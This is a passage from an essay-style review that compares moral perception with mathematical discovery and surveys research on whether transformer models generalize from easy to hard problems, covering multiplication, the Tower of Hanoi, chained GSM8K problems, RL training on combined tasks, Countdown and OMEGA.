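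4. Choose the factors so that the resulting sums are simple. This leads to the strange definition, and $a_n$ ends up with the factor $(1+1/n)^n$, which is always less than $e$.

Each move responds to the failure of the one before, and none requires a flash of genius.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has turned this idea into a research programme. In *How can it be feasible to find proofs?* (2022), he asks how mathematicians can regularly find proofs when there is probably no efficient method for finding them in general. He answers that the theorems they prove are a special group, whose proofs people can discover through moves that make sense at the time. His team at Cambridge is trying to identify these moves and write programs that use them. They aim for motivated proofs, in which a reader can see how someone could have thought of each step.

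Motivated versions of old proofs are weak evidence that discovery consists of small, learnable moves, because it is easy to invent a reason for trying a step once you know that it works. Stronger evidence would be a program that used a fixed list of moves to prove theorems that hadn't influenced the list. The search would also have to be short, since an exhaustive search finds any proof eventually. If the list stopped growing as researchers extended the work to new areas of mathematics, that would strongly support the view. If every new area required new moves, people would still need insight to find them.

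Ohlsson (2012) argues in *The Problems with Problem Solving* that Newell and Simon's search for general problem-solving strategies failed, which is a reason for caution about Gowers's programme. The programme could still succeed with moves specific to mathematics, but these would be little help in ethics.

### Seeing a person differently

People can also change how they represent a moral situation. In *The Idea of Perfection*, Iris Murdoch imagines a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife vulgar, noisy and tiresomely juvenile, though she always treats her well. Then she reminds herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and looks again. She now finds the young woman refreshingly simple, cheerful and delightfully youthful. Murdoch suggests that the couple may have emigrated or the young woman may have died, to make clear that the mother's behaviour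 doesn't change.

Adding up reasons and counting the interactions a moral rule might contain both require a list of features. The mother-in-law in Iris Murdoch's example changes the list she uses to describe her daughter-in-law, much as someone working on the mutilated chessboard problem stops moving dominoes around and starts counting the colours of the squares. If she had only weighed "vulgar" and "noisy" more carefully, she would probably have reached the same harsh verdict with greater confidence.

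But someone who counts colours can tell whether a colouring helps, because a helpful one soon leads to a proof. The mother-in-law reaches a kinder verdict on her daughter-in-law whether or not her new description is accurate. Murdoch accepts that some people would say the mother-in-law is deluding herself, but stipulates a case in which she is moved by love or justice. The mother-in-law could ask other people who know the young woman, but they would also have to decide whether to call her noisy or cheerful.

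In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that someone deliberating about how to reach a goal works backwards from it, like a geometer analysing a figure, until he reaches something he can do immediately. This is quite close to step-chaining. But Aristotle also thought it was hard to specify how angry to be, with whom and for how long, and left such judgments to perception. He compared the perception that practical wisdom requires to recognising a triangle, so he didn't think such perception was unique to ethics.

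John McDowell develops a similar view in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). On his account, when a virtuous person properly sees that a friend needs comforting, the need "silences" the fun of staying at a party as a reason to stay, rather than outweighing it. People might learn to see situations this way from experience, as chess players learn to notice patterns of colour, but they would need to experience the right cases.

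Aristotle observed that young people can become good at geometry but not practically wise, because wisdom requires experience of particular situations. This suggests that people need to see a wider variety of cases to learn ethics than to learn mathematics. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because young geometers learn definitions that earlier geometers had to find for themselves.

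## Transformers on arithmetic and algorithmic tasks

Multiplying larger numbers by the school method takes more steps but no new skills. If compositional structure were enough for easy-to-hard generalization, we should see it first in multiplication. But in 2023 Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, correctly solved only 59% of problems that multiplied two three-digit numbers.

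### Three tasks with known procedures

"Faith and Fate" represents the correct procedure for each problem, such as 7 × 49, as a computation graph. It divides the number of values in the graph by the graph's depth (the length of its longest path) to measure how much a solver must keep track of at once. A graph with 60 values and a depth of 12, for example, has about five values at each stage. GPT-4's accuracy fell as this ratio rose.

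Besides multiplication, they used logic puzzles about people in a row of houses. In one puzzle, Peter, Eric and Arnold live in three houses and each likes a different sport. Arnold lives in the third house, Eric likes basketball, and the people who like tennis and soccer are neighbours. Eric must therefore live at one end. Since Arnold has the third house, Eric has the first and Peter the second. Puzzles with more houses and more facts about each resident need more deductions like this one.

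The third task was the largest-sum problem, in which no two chosen numbers may be neighbours. Let $d_i$ be the best total you can get from the $i$th number in the sequence, $a_i$, and those after it. You can skip $a_i$, or take it and skip the next number, or take nothing at all:

$$d_i = \max(d_{i+1},\; a_i + d_{i+2},\; 0).$$

For the sequence 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, working from right to left gives best totals of 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. The answer is 8, from choosing the 3 and the 5.

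### Training on almost every small problem

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, repeated the multiplication test on GPT-4 with 100 questions of each size and a prompt that didn't ask for working:

| Digits in each number | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 97% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 0% |

GPT-4 might just have seen too little arithmetic in its training. To rule this out, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, by training it further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers, 142,000 sum problems and 41,000 puzzles. For multiplication and the sum problem, they listed every possible question up to a maximum size and held back a fifth for validation and testing. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new questions of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

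They then trained GPT-3 on examples that included all the working, a format called a scratchpad. The multiplication examples went up to three-digit by two-digit numbers. GPT-3 was again nearly perfect within that range but failed completely on problems with wider or deeper graphs. This failure is more surprising, because the larger problems needed only operations that GPT-3 had been trained to write out.

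Neural networks sometimes start to generalize long after they have memorised their training examples, which researchers call grokking. To see whether this would happen with multiplication, Dziri and colleagues kept training GPT-3 for 60 passes through the data without worked steps ($50,000) and 40 passes with them ($40,000). Neither run improved results on larger numbers. Another possible cause of the failure was the way GPT-3 splits text, which can put several digits into one unit. They trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch with one unit per digit, on 90 million examples of up to four digits by four. It still failed at multiplying three-digit numbers. Because GPT2-XL hadn't learned multiplication even within its training range, the test gives little evidence about whether splitting numbers differently would help a model extend what it has learned.

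### Matching familiar fragments

Dziri and colleagues argue that the models recognised fragments of calculations from training and joined them together, without learning the general procedure. For each value in a model's working, they counted how often the part of the graph that led to it occurred in training. In multiplication and the sum problem, these fragments were much more common in training when the model's final answer was right than when it was wrong. This correlation fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because some fragments, such as those with many zeros, could be both common and easy to compute.

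They also sorted the mistakes in the models' working into three types:

- In a local error, the model starts from correct values and calculates wrongly.
- In a propagation error, it calculates correctly from values that are already wrong.
- In a restoration error, it calculates wrongly but still arrives at the correct value.

Almost every value in the early stages of the working was correct, but the proportion fell towards zero in later stages. Propagation errors, in which a correctly performed step uses a wrong earlier value, usually outnumbered local errors, in which the step itself is done wrongly. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models could perform single steps but not combine them. The error counts alone don't establish this, because a careful person who slips in the first of ten steps and does the other nine correctly would also make one local error and nine propagation errors.

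Restoration errors, in which a model gets the right value from a wrong calculation, are better evidence of memorising because following a procedure rarely produces them. These errors were common in the puzzles and the sum problem. In multiplication, the main sign of memorising was that a high share of correct products had faulty working.

Models can also get part of an answer right by a shortcut. To predict which shortcuts a model would learn, Dziri and colleagues measured how much knowing some digits of the question, $X$, reduces uncertainty about one digit of the answer, $Y$:

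$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

$H$ is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The result is 1 if $X$ determines $Y$, as the last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, and 0 if $X$ gives no information about $Y$. For the product of two three-digit numbers, the value is 0.79 when $X$ is the numbers' first digits and $Y$ is the product's first digit, but only 0.10 when $X$ is their last digits and $Y$ is the product's second-to-last digit. Consistent with these values, the models often got the first and last digits right even when the whole answer was wrong.

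### Relearning the parts

In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples their models needed to learn to combine parts. They first made sure that the models had mastered every part, because a model can't combine parts it hasn't learned.

In one task, the solver follows a trail through a list of words. The last two letters of each word on the trail are the first two letters of the next, wherever it is in the list. For each word on the trail, the solver writes down the word immediately to its right in the list. The model was a transformer with 150 million parameters. It trained on this task alongside simpler ones that covered each skill, such as copying a list, copying it backwards and following a trail.

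The model learned all of these simpler tasks. If it had reused them, it should have needed fewer examples to learn the combined task than to learn all the parts from scratch. Instead it needed about a million, roughly ten times as many as all the parts together. Training on the parts gave it no significant advantage over a model trained only on the combined task. Thomm and colleagues found the same pattern in three other tasks, including multiplication and the sum problem.

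They also wrote a simple search program with 121 adjustable settings. When they gave it the simpler tasks as ready-made operations, it learned the combined task from one example. The comparison favours the program, which received the parts separately and didn't have to find them inside itself. But the result shows that one example contains enough information for a learner built to combine parts.

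Some skill did transfer in the other direction. A model that had already learned the combined task learned one of its parts more easily than an untrained model did, though it still needed between 25,000 and 50,000 examples. Its solution may therefore have contained usable parts, even though the model hadn't learned the combined task by putting parts together.

### What a transformer can compute

These failures may occur because no transformer can represent the right procedure, or because training doesn't find it. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves some limits on what transformers can represent.

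A transformer processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, several attention heads collect information from the text by taking weighted averages. Peng and colleagues considered a single layer and a text that lists everyone's mother and then everyone's profession, followed by a question such as "What is the profession of John's mother?" Their proof compares the layer to three people:

1. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.
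2. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that the answer depends on Helen, so her message has to cover everybody. With $n$ people and $n$ possible professions, this takes $n\log_2 n$ bits.
3. Suppose the layer has $H$ heads, and each produces $d$ numbers with $p$ bits of precision. The part of the text with the professions can then contribute at most $H(d+1)p$ bits to the answer.
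4. If $H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n$, some different lists of professions have the same effect on the layer, so it must sometimes answer wrongly.

With 8 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits of precision, the limit is 8,320 bits, and the theorem applies when there are at least 855 people. Even with 1,000 people, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 5.5%. As Peng and colleagues point out, the proof also does not hold for models with more than one layer, and practical language models have many.

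They have a separate argument for transformers with any fixed number of layers. Such a transformer can compute its next output using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the length of the text. Most computer scientists believe this is too little for some problems, including working out the output of an arbitrary circuit described in the text. If they are right, no such transformer can solve every large problem of that kind in one pass. The argument depends on unproven conjectures and doesn't establish how large a problem has to be before the limit matters.

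Peng and colleagues think this largely explains the results in *Faith and Fate*, but that seems doubtful for multiplication. Their theorem is about circuits of any shape, whereas long multiplication always follows the same pattern. Dziri and colleagues say that transformers can express all three of their tasks. If so, their models failed because training didn't find the procedure. Writing out intermediate steps also gives a transformer extra memory, which the argument about memory doesn't account for. However, Peng and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, the number of written steps needed to combine many lookups grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$.

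### Formats that help

Length generalization means doing a task on longer inputs than those in training. Ito and colleagues point out that researchers use the term for two tests. In one, a model trains on small numbers and has to add or multiply larger ones. In the other, it has to handle more numbers at once, which makes the circuit bigger.

Part of the difficulty comes from the code a transformer attaches to each symbol to mark its position. A model that has never trained on an eleventh digit has not learned to use the code for that place. Qiu and colleagues report that Shen and colleagues attributed some of transformers' arithmetic failures to reliance on position and proposed a remedy.

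A simpler change is to have the model write the answer backwards. In 47,134 × 9 = 424,206, the first digit of the answer depends on carries that start from the units. A model that writes the units first can use the digits it has already written to work out the next one. When Qiu and colleagues tested small transformers with three attention heads on multiplication by one-digit numbers, reversing the answer raised accuracy from 89.8% to 99.3%. They report that, with further changes, a tiny transformer exceeded 99.9% on five-digit multiplication, where GPT-4 had scored zero. So a transformer can learn five-digit multiplication, although this doesn't show that it could multiply six-digit numbers without more training.

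How the work is divided into steps also matters. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model with only about 10.6 million parameters. To find 983 × 43, it split the numbers into 900 + 80 + 3 and 40 + 3 and multiplied each part of one by each part of the other. It got single-digit products such as 9 × 4 right and counted the zeros correctly. But the format then required it to add all the results, up to nine of them, in one step, and it scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication. That step was too big for the model, which could add two numbers almost perfectly, so the natural remedy is to have it add the results one at a time and write a running total.

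*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) describes a conjecture by Zhou and colleagues that transformers should be able to handle inputs longer than those they were trained on if the procedure has a sufficiently simple program in RASP, a small programming language that imitates the operations of a transformer. This would explain why reversing the digits helps so much even though the mathematical problem is the same. If the conjecture is right, whether a learner can extend a chain of steps depends partly on how the steps are written.

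Models can also supply their own harder examples. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists reversed digits, detailed working and self-improvement among the proposed remedies for failures in arithmetic. In self-improvement, a model trains on its own solutions. For example, if a model that has mastered five-digit problems is usually right on six-digit ones, its best six-digit answers can become the next training set. The model still trains on hard examples, so this isn't quite the same as learning from easy cases alone.

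### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

By 2025, companies were using RL to train models to write long chains of thought before they answered. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several of these reasoning models on puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution has $2^n-1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

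Shojaee and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning models on four types of puzzle. Ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models on the easiest problems, reasoning models did better on problems of medium difficulty, and both scored zero on the hardest. As problems approached the difficulty at which both scored zero, the reasoning models wrote less, even though they were well below their length limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve planning problems.

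*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test confused solving a puzzle with writing out a very long answer. Shojaee and colleagues had allowed 64,000 tokens (word-fragments) per answer, but a full solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves and would exceed that limit even at three tokens a move. When several models were asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they wrote one with very high accuracy.

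The limit on length can't fully explain the failures, however. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), performance in the Apple tests fell sharply beyond about eight disks, which need only 255 moves. The programs aren't strong evidence of reasoning either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a common textbook exercise and the models could have remembered the code. Still, a model that can write the right program but breaks the rules when it lists the moves has failed to carry out the procedure, not to find it.

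A small, constant error rate per move can explain a sudden collapse in accuracy. If each move has a 0.999 chance of being correct, the $p^n$ model gives an 88% chance of solving the puzzle with seven disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. The error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder problems, which is the more interesting result.

The *Comment* also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move. Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, has much shorter solutions, but each step can allow many possible moves, and finding the shortest solution is NP-hard. Models could therefore complete more than a hundred moves of Hanoi and still fail puzzles that require far fewer.

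The Apple team's river-crossing puzzle has a different problem, which is that some versions of it can't be solved. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. For larger groups, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three. No more than five pairs can cross in such a boat, so any model will fail with six.

### Failures without tools in 2026

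*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model losing its place in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle when it doesn't reason at length. With seven disks, Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves, then put disk 5 on the smaller disk 3. It made more illegal moves and stopped after move 63, stating that it had finished, although the puzzle needs at least 127 moves. Larger models that write a chain of thought can now keep going for much longer. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, GPT-5 completed 2,100 steps, slightly more than the minimum number of moves for 11 disks.

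Models that have to answer immediately still have trouble with multiplication. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now get over 90% of three-digit problems right without writing any reasoning, but that even the leading ones can't do five-digit problems. This is a clear improvement on GPT-4 in 2023, but the models still don't have a procedure that works on numbers of any length in one pass. The weakness matters less in everyday use, because a model can write out its working or use a calculator.

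Small models' mistakes suggest that the models don't use the school method of multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested models on nearly 17,000 multiplication problems, which they had to answer without working or tools. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with about 44% for guessing. A slip in carrying usually puts a digit off by one, which turns an odd digit into an even one or the reverse.

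Bolton and colleagues think the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in models from Meta and Google, which got fewer than 30% of the problems right. In the highest columns, even Qwen3.5-2B's errors were mostly off by one. Not all small models multiply this way, but the result shows that a model can get close to the right answer without following the steps that lead to it.

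### Whether the fault lies with transformers

Each of these tasks is about as well suited to chaining steps as any task could be, yet many models learned the steps without learning to carry out longer chains of them. So a model may not learn compositionally even when the domain is compositional. If a model handled simple moral cases well and complicated ones badly, that alone wouldn't show that moral reasons don't compose, because models have failed in the same way at multiplication.

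These results are all about transformers, and mostly about transformers that learned by imitating examples. A different design might learn the chain. Dziri and colleagues cite work by Schwarzschild, Bansal and others on networks that apply the same weights repeatedly, and so can run more rounds on a harder problem. Those networks generalized from easy examples to hard ones. Thomm and colleagues got poor results from a variant of their model based on the Universal Transformer, which uses a similar idea, but they didn't pursue it systematically.

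Some of the difficulty would affect any learner. Dziri and colleagues' theorems about accumulating errors apply to anything that has a fixed chance of failing at each step and seldom corrects its mistakes, including a person working by hand.

Training can make a large difference even when the design stays the same. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) describes transformers that learned to move around an artificial world of 1,024 states, where a rule linked one kind of move to combinations of others. Models that trained only on single moves couldn't use the rule to predict moves they hadn't seen. Models that trained on paths of two moves could, and they improved as they saw more examples of the rule:

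| Examples of the rule in training | Accuracy on unseen moves |
|---|---|
| 31 | 2% |
| 128 | 11% |
| 256 | 24% |
| 512 | 62% |
| 922 | 93% |

The objection is therefore right that the early failures don't show what every learner, or even every transformer, must do. But it supports the distinction between a domain's structure and what a learner picks up from it, since changing only the training changed the result. The models in this experiment had to train on combinations of moves, not just single moves, but the combinations could be short. When the unseen moves followed directly from ones in the training data, models trained on paths of two moves did as well as those trained on paths of four.

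## Training and testing models on chained and combined mathematics problems

Long multiplication is an extreme case of chaining, because its parts are too small to count as problems. Researchers have also used whole mathematics problems as the parts. They can link two school problems that a model can solve separately, then check whether it solves the pair as often as its separate scores predict. They can also train a model on linked school problems and see whether it gets better at competition mathematics, as it should if hard mathematics is mostly a chain of easy mathematics.

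### Predicting the score on a pair

If a model solves 80% of the problems in one set and 70% in another, it should solve 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs that link a problem from each set, assuming that linking adds no difficulty and errors are independent. In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues tested models on pairs of school word problems in which the second problem uses the answer to the first, and most models scored below this prediction. Shah and colleagues reported the same year that accuracy on problems needing two mathematical skills is close to the square of accuracy on problems needing one, so a model that solves 80% of single-skill problems should solve about 64% of two-skill problems.

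Step-chaining predicts the square when the two steps are equally difficult. But a score close to the square isn't strong evidence for step-chaining, since a score could fall by about that much for other reasons, such as the need to work out how the two skills fit together.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, made longer chains from GSM8K, the set of school word problems. One of their examples has three parts:

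1. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting, and she babysat for 50 minutes. How much did she earn?
2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and she has half the money. She then gets $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents. How much is she still short?
3. James writes a letter with that many pages to each of two friends, twice a week. How many pages does he write in a year?

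Weng earned $10, so the wallet costs $100. Betty has $50 and receives $45, so she needs $5 more. James therefore writes 5 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 1,040 pages. Someone who mistakenly paid Weng for a full hour would calculate that Betty needs $15 more and that James writes 3,120 pages, even if every other step were correct.

The table compares the product prediction with the results of Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters. The last column gives its results after RL on chains of up to five problems.

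| Problems in the chain | Predicted from single problems | Before training | After training on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% | 9.8% |

The untrained model solved only about half as many pairs as the product predicts. Motwani and colleagues conclude that a chain requires skills that its separate problems don't, such as keeping track of earlier answers. They write the probability that everything is still correct after problem $j$ as

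$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1},$$

where $p$ is the model's reliability on single problems and $\sigma_j$ is its reliability at whatever else the chain demands at that point. For pairs, their figures imply that $\sigma_2$ was 0.51 before training and 0.79 afterwards, while $p$ rose only from 0.83 to 0.86. So most of the improvement came from handling the link between the problems. However, $\sigma_j$ is just the part of the result that $p$ doesn't explain, and giving it a symbol doesn't show what the missing skill is.

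### Training on linked problems

The order of training strongly affected accuracy. Motwani and colleagues trained the model on single problems, then pairs, then longer chains, adding one problem at a time and rewarding only the final answer. With the same amount of computing, training on single problems alone raised accuracy on pairs only to 37.1%. Training on chains of five alone left accuracy on those chains at 1.5%, and training on a random mixture of lengths reduced accuracy on pairs to 12.7%.

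A model that starts with chains of five gets about one in 28 right, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. If it first learns to solve shorter chains, it succeeds more often on longer ones. Motwani and colleagues prove, for a simplified learner, that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length when training starts at full length, but only polynomially when the length increases gradually.

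The trained model also improved on problems that weren't built by combining simpler ones. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary RL on single school problems. On 500 competition problems from MATH, it rose from 64.2% to 69.2%. These gains are evidence for step-chaining, because the training contained no mathematics harder than school problems such as calculating a babysitter's wages. But doubling the AIME score means solving about three problems out of 30 instead of one and a half, and practice at chaining easy problems didn't give the model what it needed to solve the other 27.

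RL might only make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find with enough attempts. To test this, Motwani and colleagues gave each model up to 128 attempts at chains of six, seven and eight problems. The model trained on chains still did better than the original, whereas a model trained on single problems soon lost its advantage. So training on chains seems to have taught the small model something new about them.

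In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) linked harder problems and used larger models. In the first problem of their example, the solver finds the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7|=3$. The solutions are 5 and 2, so the sum, $X$, is 7. In the second, the solver simplifies an algebraic expression in which $Y$ has replaced the number 1. In the combined problem, $Y$ is 6 less than $X$, so the solver has to find $X$ before simplifying the expression.

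They trained models on linked pairs of MATH problems and then tested them on linked triples, which were longer than any chain in the training:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | RL on the original problems | RL on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Every model improved, so training on short chains helps models in this size range solve longer ones. The smallest model improved the most. After training on the original problems, the 30-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-billion-parameter one, so the results in the table don't consistently improve with model size.

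Further comparisons with the smallest model suggest that the link between problems matters. The model averaged 28.1% on six standard tests after training on the original problems and 30.3% after training on the same number of linked pairs. When Xu and colleagues put the same problems next to each other without linking them, the average fell to 24.8%. When they linked the problems but supplied the intermediate value, it was 28.0%. Training on single problems, then pairs, then triples raised the average to 36.4%, though part of that gain may come from the additional training.

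The individual MATH problems aren't easy, however, so a model that practises on linked pairs of them also practises whatever insight each problem requires. Xu and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that models can be trained to chain problems than that chaining is what makes competition mathematics hard.

### Practising the parts or the combinations

The simplest form of step-chaining implies that practicing the separate steps is enough. Two studies from 2026 compared that kind of practice with practicing short combinations of steps, using tasks where the steps are easy to define.

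Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used 24 functions that change a string of letters. Suppose, for illustration, that $f$ reverses a string and $g$ repeats its last letter. Then $g(f(\text{cat}))$ is "tacc", while $f(g(\text{cat}))$ is "ttac". The team first had a model imitate worked solutions to combinations of three functions, and then gave it RL on either single functions or combinations of three. They tested it on new combinations of four:

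| Training | Accuracy on new combinations of four |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.8% |
| Imitation, then RL on single functions | 14.8% |
| Imitation, then RL on combinations of three | 42.6% |

The model trained only on combinations also became good at single functions. In another experiment, Kong and colleagues removed a third of the functions from the RL stage. Putting them back as isolated exercises didn't help much with deeper combinations, but putting them back inside combinations did. A model can apply a function correctly on its own and still be poor at using it alongside others.

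He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry in tasks on data structures, which programs use to store information. In one task, the model starts with the list [1, 2, 3], inserts 4 at position 2, deletes the item at position 0, and inserts 5 at position 1. Counting positions from zero, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on single insertions and deletions improved performance on those single operations but gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed them, while training on sequences improved performance on both kinds of task.

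The difference was greatest on the task that divides into branches whose results the model has to combine later. All the models were almost perfect at the separate operations in this task. But as the problems grew, the models trained on single operations quickly fell to nearly zero accuracy on the whole task. Those trained on whole tasks did much better, though their accuracy still fell sharply on larger problems.

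He and colleagues also prove a bound that helps explain the asymmetry. If a model's error rate on single steps is $\varepsilon$, its failure rate on a chain of $T$ steps is at most

$$C_T\,\varepsilon.$$

The coverage factor $C_T$ measures how well the single-step exercises represent the situations within a chain. It can't be less than $T$, the number of steps. With 30 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and perfect coverage, the model fails at most 3% of the time. If one common situation is ten times rarer in the exercises than in real chains, that limit rises to 30%. If a situation never occurs in the exercises, such as a choice between several branches, a low error rate on single steps doesn't limit how often the model fails on chains. A chain can therefore contain situations that are new to the model even if the model has practiced every operation in it.

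The models in both studies improved on chains longer than those in training, so the results count against only the simplest version of step-chaining. A defender of step-chaining can say that the easy cases need to include short combinations, just as the models that navigated an artificial world needed to train on two-move paths. But neither study compared the two kinds of practice on mathematics problems, and most of their tasks specify every operation and its order.

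### Length and shape in Countdown

In the puzzle Countdown, the solver gets some numbers and a target, and has to find an order of operations that reaches the target, using each number once with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. With 4, 3, 2 and 2, for example, you can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown to separate two kinds of generalization that most experiments mix: solving longer puzzles, and solving puzzles of a familiar length with an unfamiliar arrangement of operations.

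They trained Qwen-2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles at least once. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 75% and 45%. One success in 32 attempts is a lenient standard, but the results show that the models could extend what they had learned to longer puzzles.

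To test new arrangements, Park and colleagues removed from training every puzzle whose solution has the form $A/B+C$, and every four-number puzzle that extends this form. The smallest model still learned to solve such puzzles, first with three numbers and then with four. Before RL, the model could already write expressions of this form but hardly ever did so for the right puzzle. RL taught it when to use them without ever rewarding it for doing so. This is compositional generalization in the full sense, and some of the best evidence that models can recombine mathematical steps in ways they haven't practised.

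Puzzles of the same length weren't equally hard, however. Consider making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. One solution is

$$8 \div (3 - 8 \div 3) = 8 \div \tfrac13 = 24.$$

You have to write "8 ÷" before the complicated part, and dividing 8 looks like a poor way to reach 24 unless you already know that the rest equals one third. Park and colleagues measured how often the expressions a model gave as answers were correct. The smallest model was correct 61% of the time when its answer divided one number by a combination of three, 77% when it divided a combination of three by one number, and 88% when it divided one pair by another. All three forms have four numbers and three operations, so the number of steps can't explain the difference.

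Park and colleagues call this a "lookahead bottleneck" and regard it as fundamental, but some of their own results are reasons to be cautious about that claim. The gap between 61% and 77% narrows to 80% and 83% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Models that learned by imitating solutions instead of through RL also mastered the arrangements in a different order. So the difficulty of an arrangement depends on how the model learned as well as on the mathematics.

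They also looked at a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. In the model's training examples, 35% of the proofs that split the goal into two parts had most of the work in the second part. Among such proofs that the model wrote after RL, the share was 29%. This fits the Countdown results, but they had no access to the model from just before RL, so they can't confidently attribute the change to RL.

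### Three tests in *OMEGA*

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on more than new lengths and arrangements. It uses 40 problem templates in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. From each template, a program can generate as many problems as needed at a chosen level of difficulty and work out the answers, so the researchers can control exactly what a model has practised. They used the templates to create three out-of-distribution tests based on the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity.

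| Test | Practice | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count certain rectangles in a regular octagon | Count them in a regular dodecagon |
| Compositional | Find the highest common factor of two integers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the highest common factor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words you can make from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the $n$-letter words you can make from $n-1$ copies each of a, b and c |

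The word problems are an example of a change of strategy. To solve the practice problem, you can list the possible numbers of c's, a's and t's, such as three, one and one, and count the arrangements of each. The six cases give 130 words in total. For the test problem, the number of cases grows with $n$, so it is much easier to imagine an unlimited supply of letters, which gives $3^n$ words, and then remove the three words that use a single letter $n$ times. The answer is $3^n-3$. This solution is shorter than the one for the practice problem, but finding it requires a method other than listing cases.

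Sun and colleagues first tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. All did well on the easiest problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero as the difficulty rose. The team then examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers line by line on one family of problems, about the rank of a matrix. As these problems got harder, calculation fell from about 65% of the working to less than 40%, and guesses about the answer replaced it. The remaining calculations were more reliable than those on easier problems. In the $p^n$ model, the solver attempts every step and occasionally makes a mistake, whereas DeepSeek-R1 increasingly left steps out.

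They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using 1,000 problems for each test. In the exploratory test, the model trained on the two easiest levels and was tested on the next. Training improved accuracy at the harder level much more for some types of problem than for others. On logic puzzles about people in houses, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the levels used in training and by 53 at the harder level. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On highest common factors, accuracy at the third level rose only from 6% to 10%, and accuracy at the fifth stayed at 3% even when the training included the first four levels.

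In the compositional test, the model practised two skills separately and then attempted problems that needed both. Its accuracy on the separate skills usually rose a lot, but its accuracy on the combined problems rose only slightly or not at all, as with highest common factors of polynomials. The best two pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and these gains shrank when the team replaced one of the skills with a related one. Sun and colleagues conclude that RL helps models combine skills only when the skills are conceptually close.

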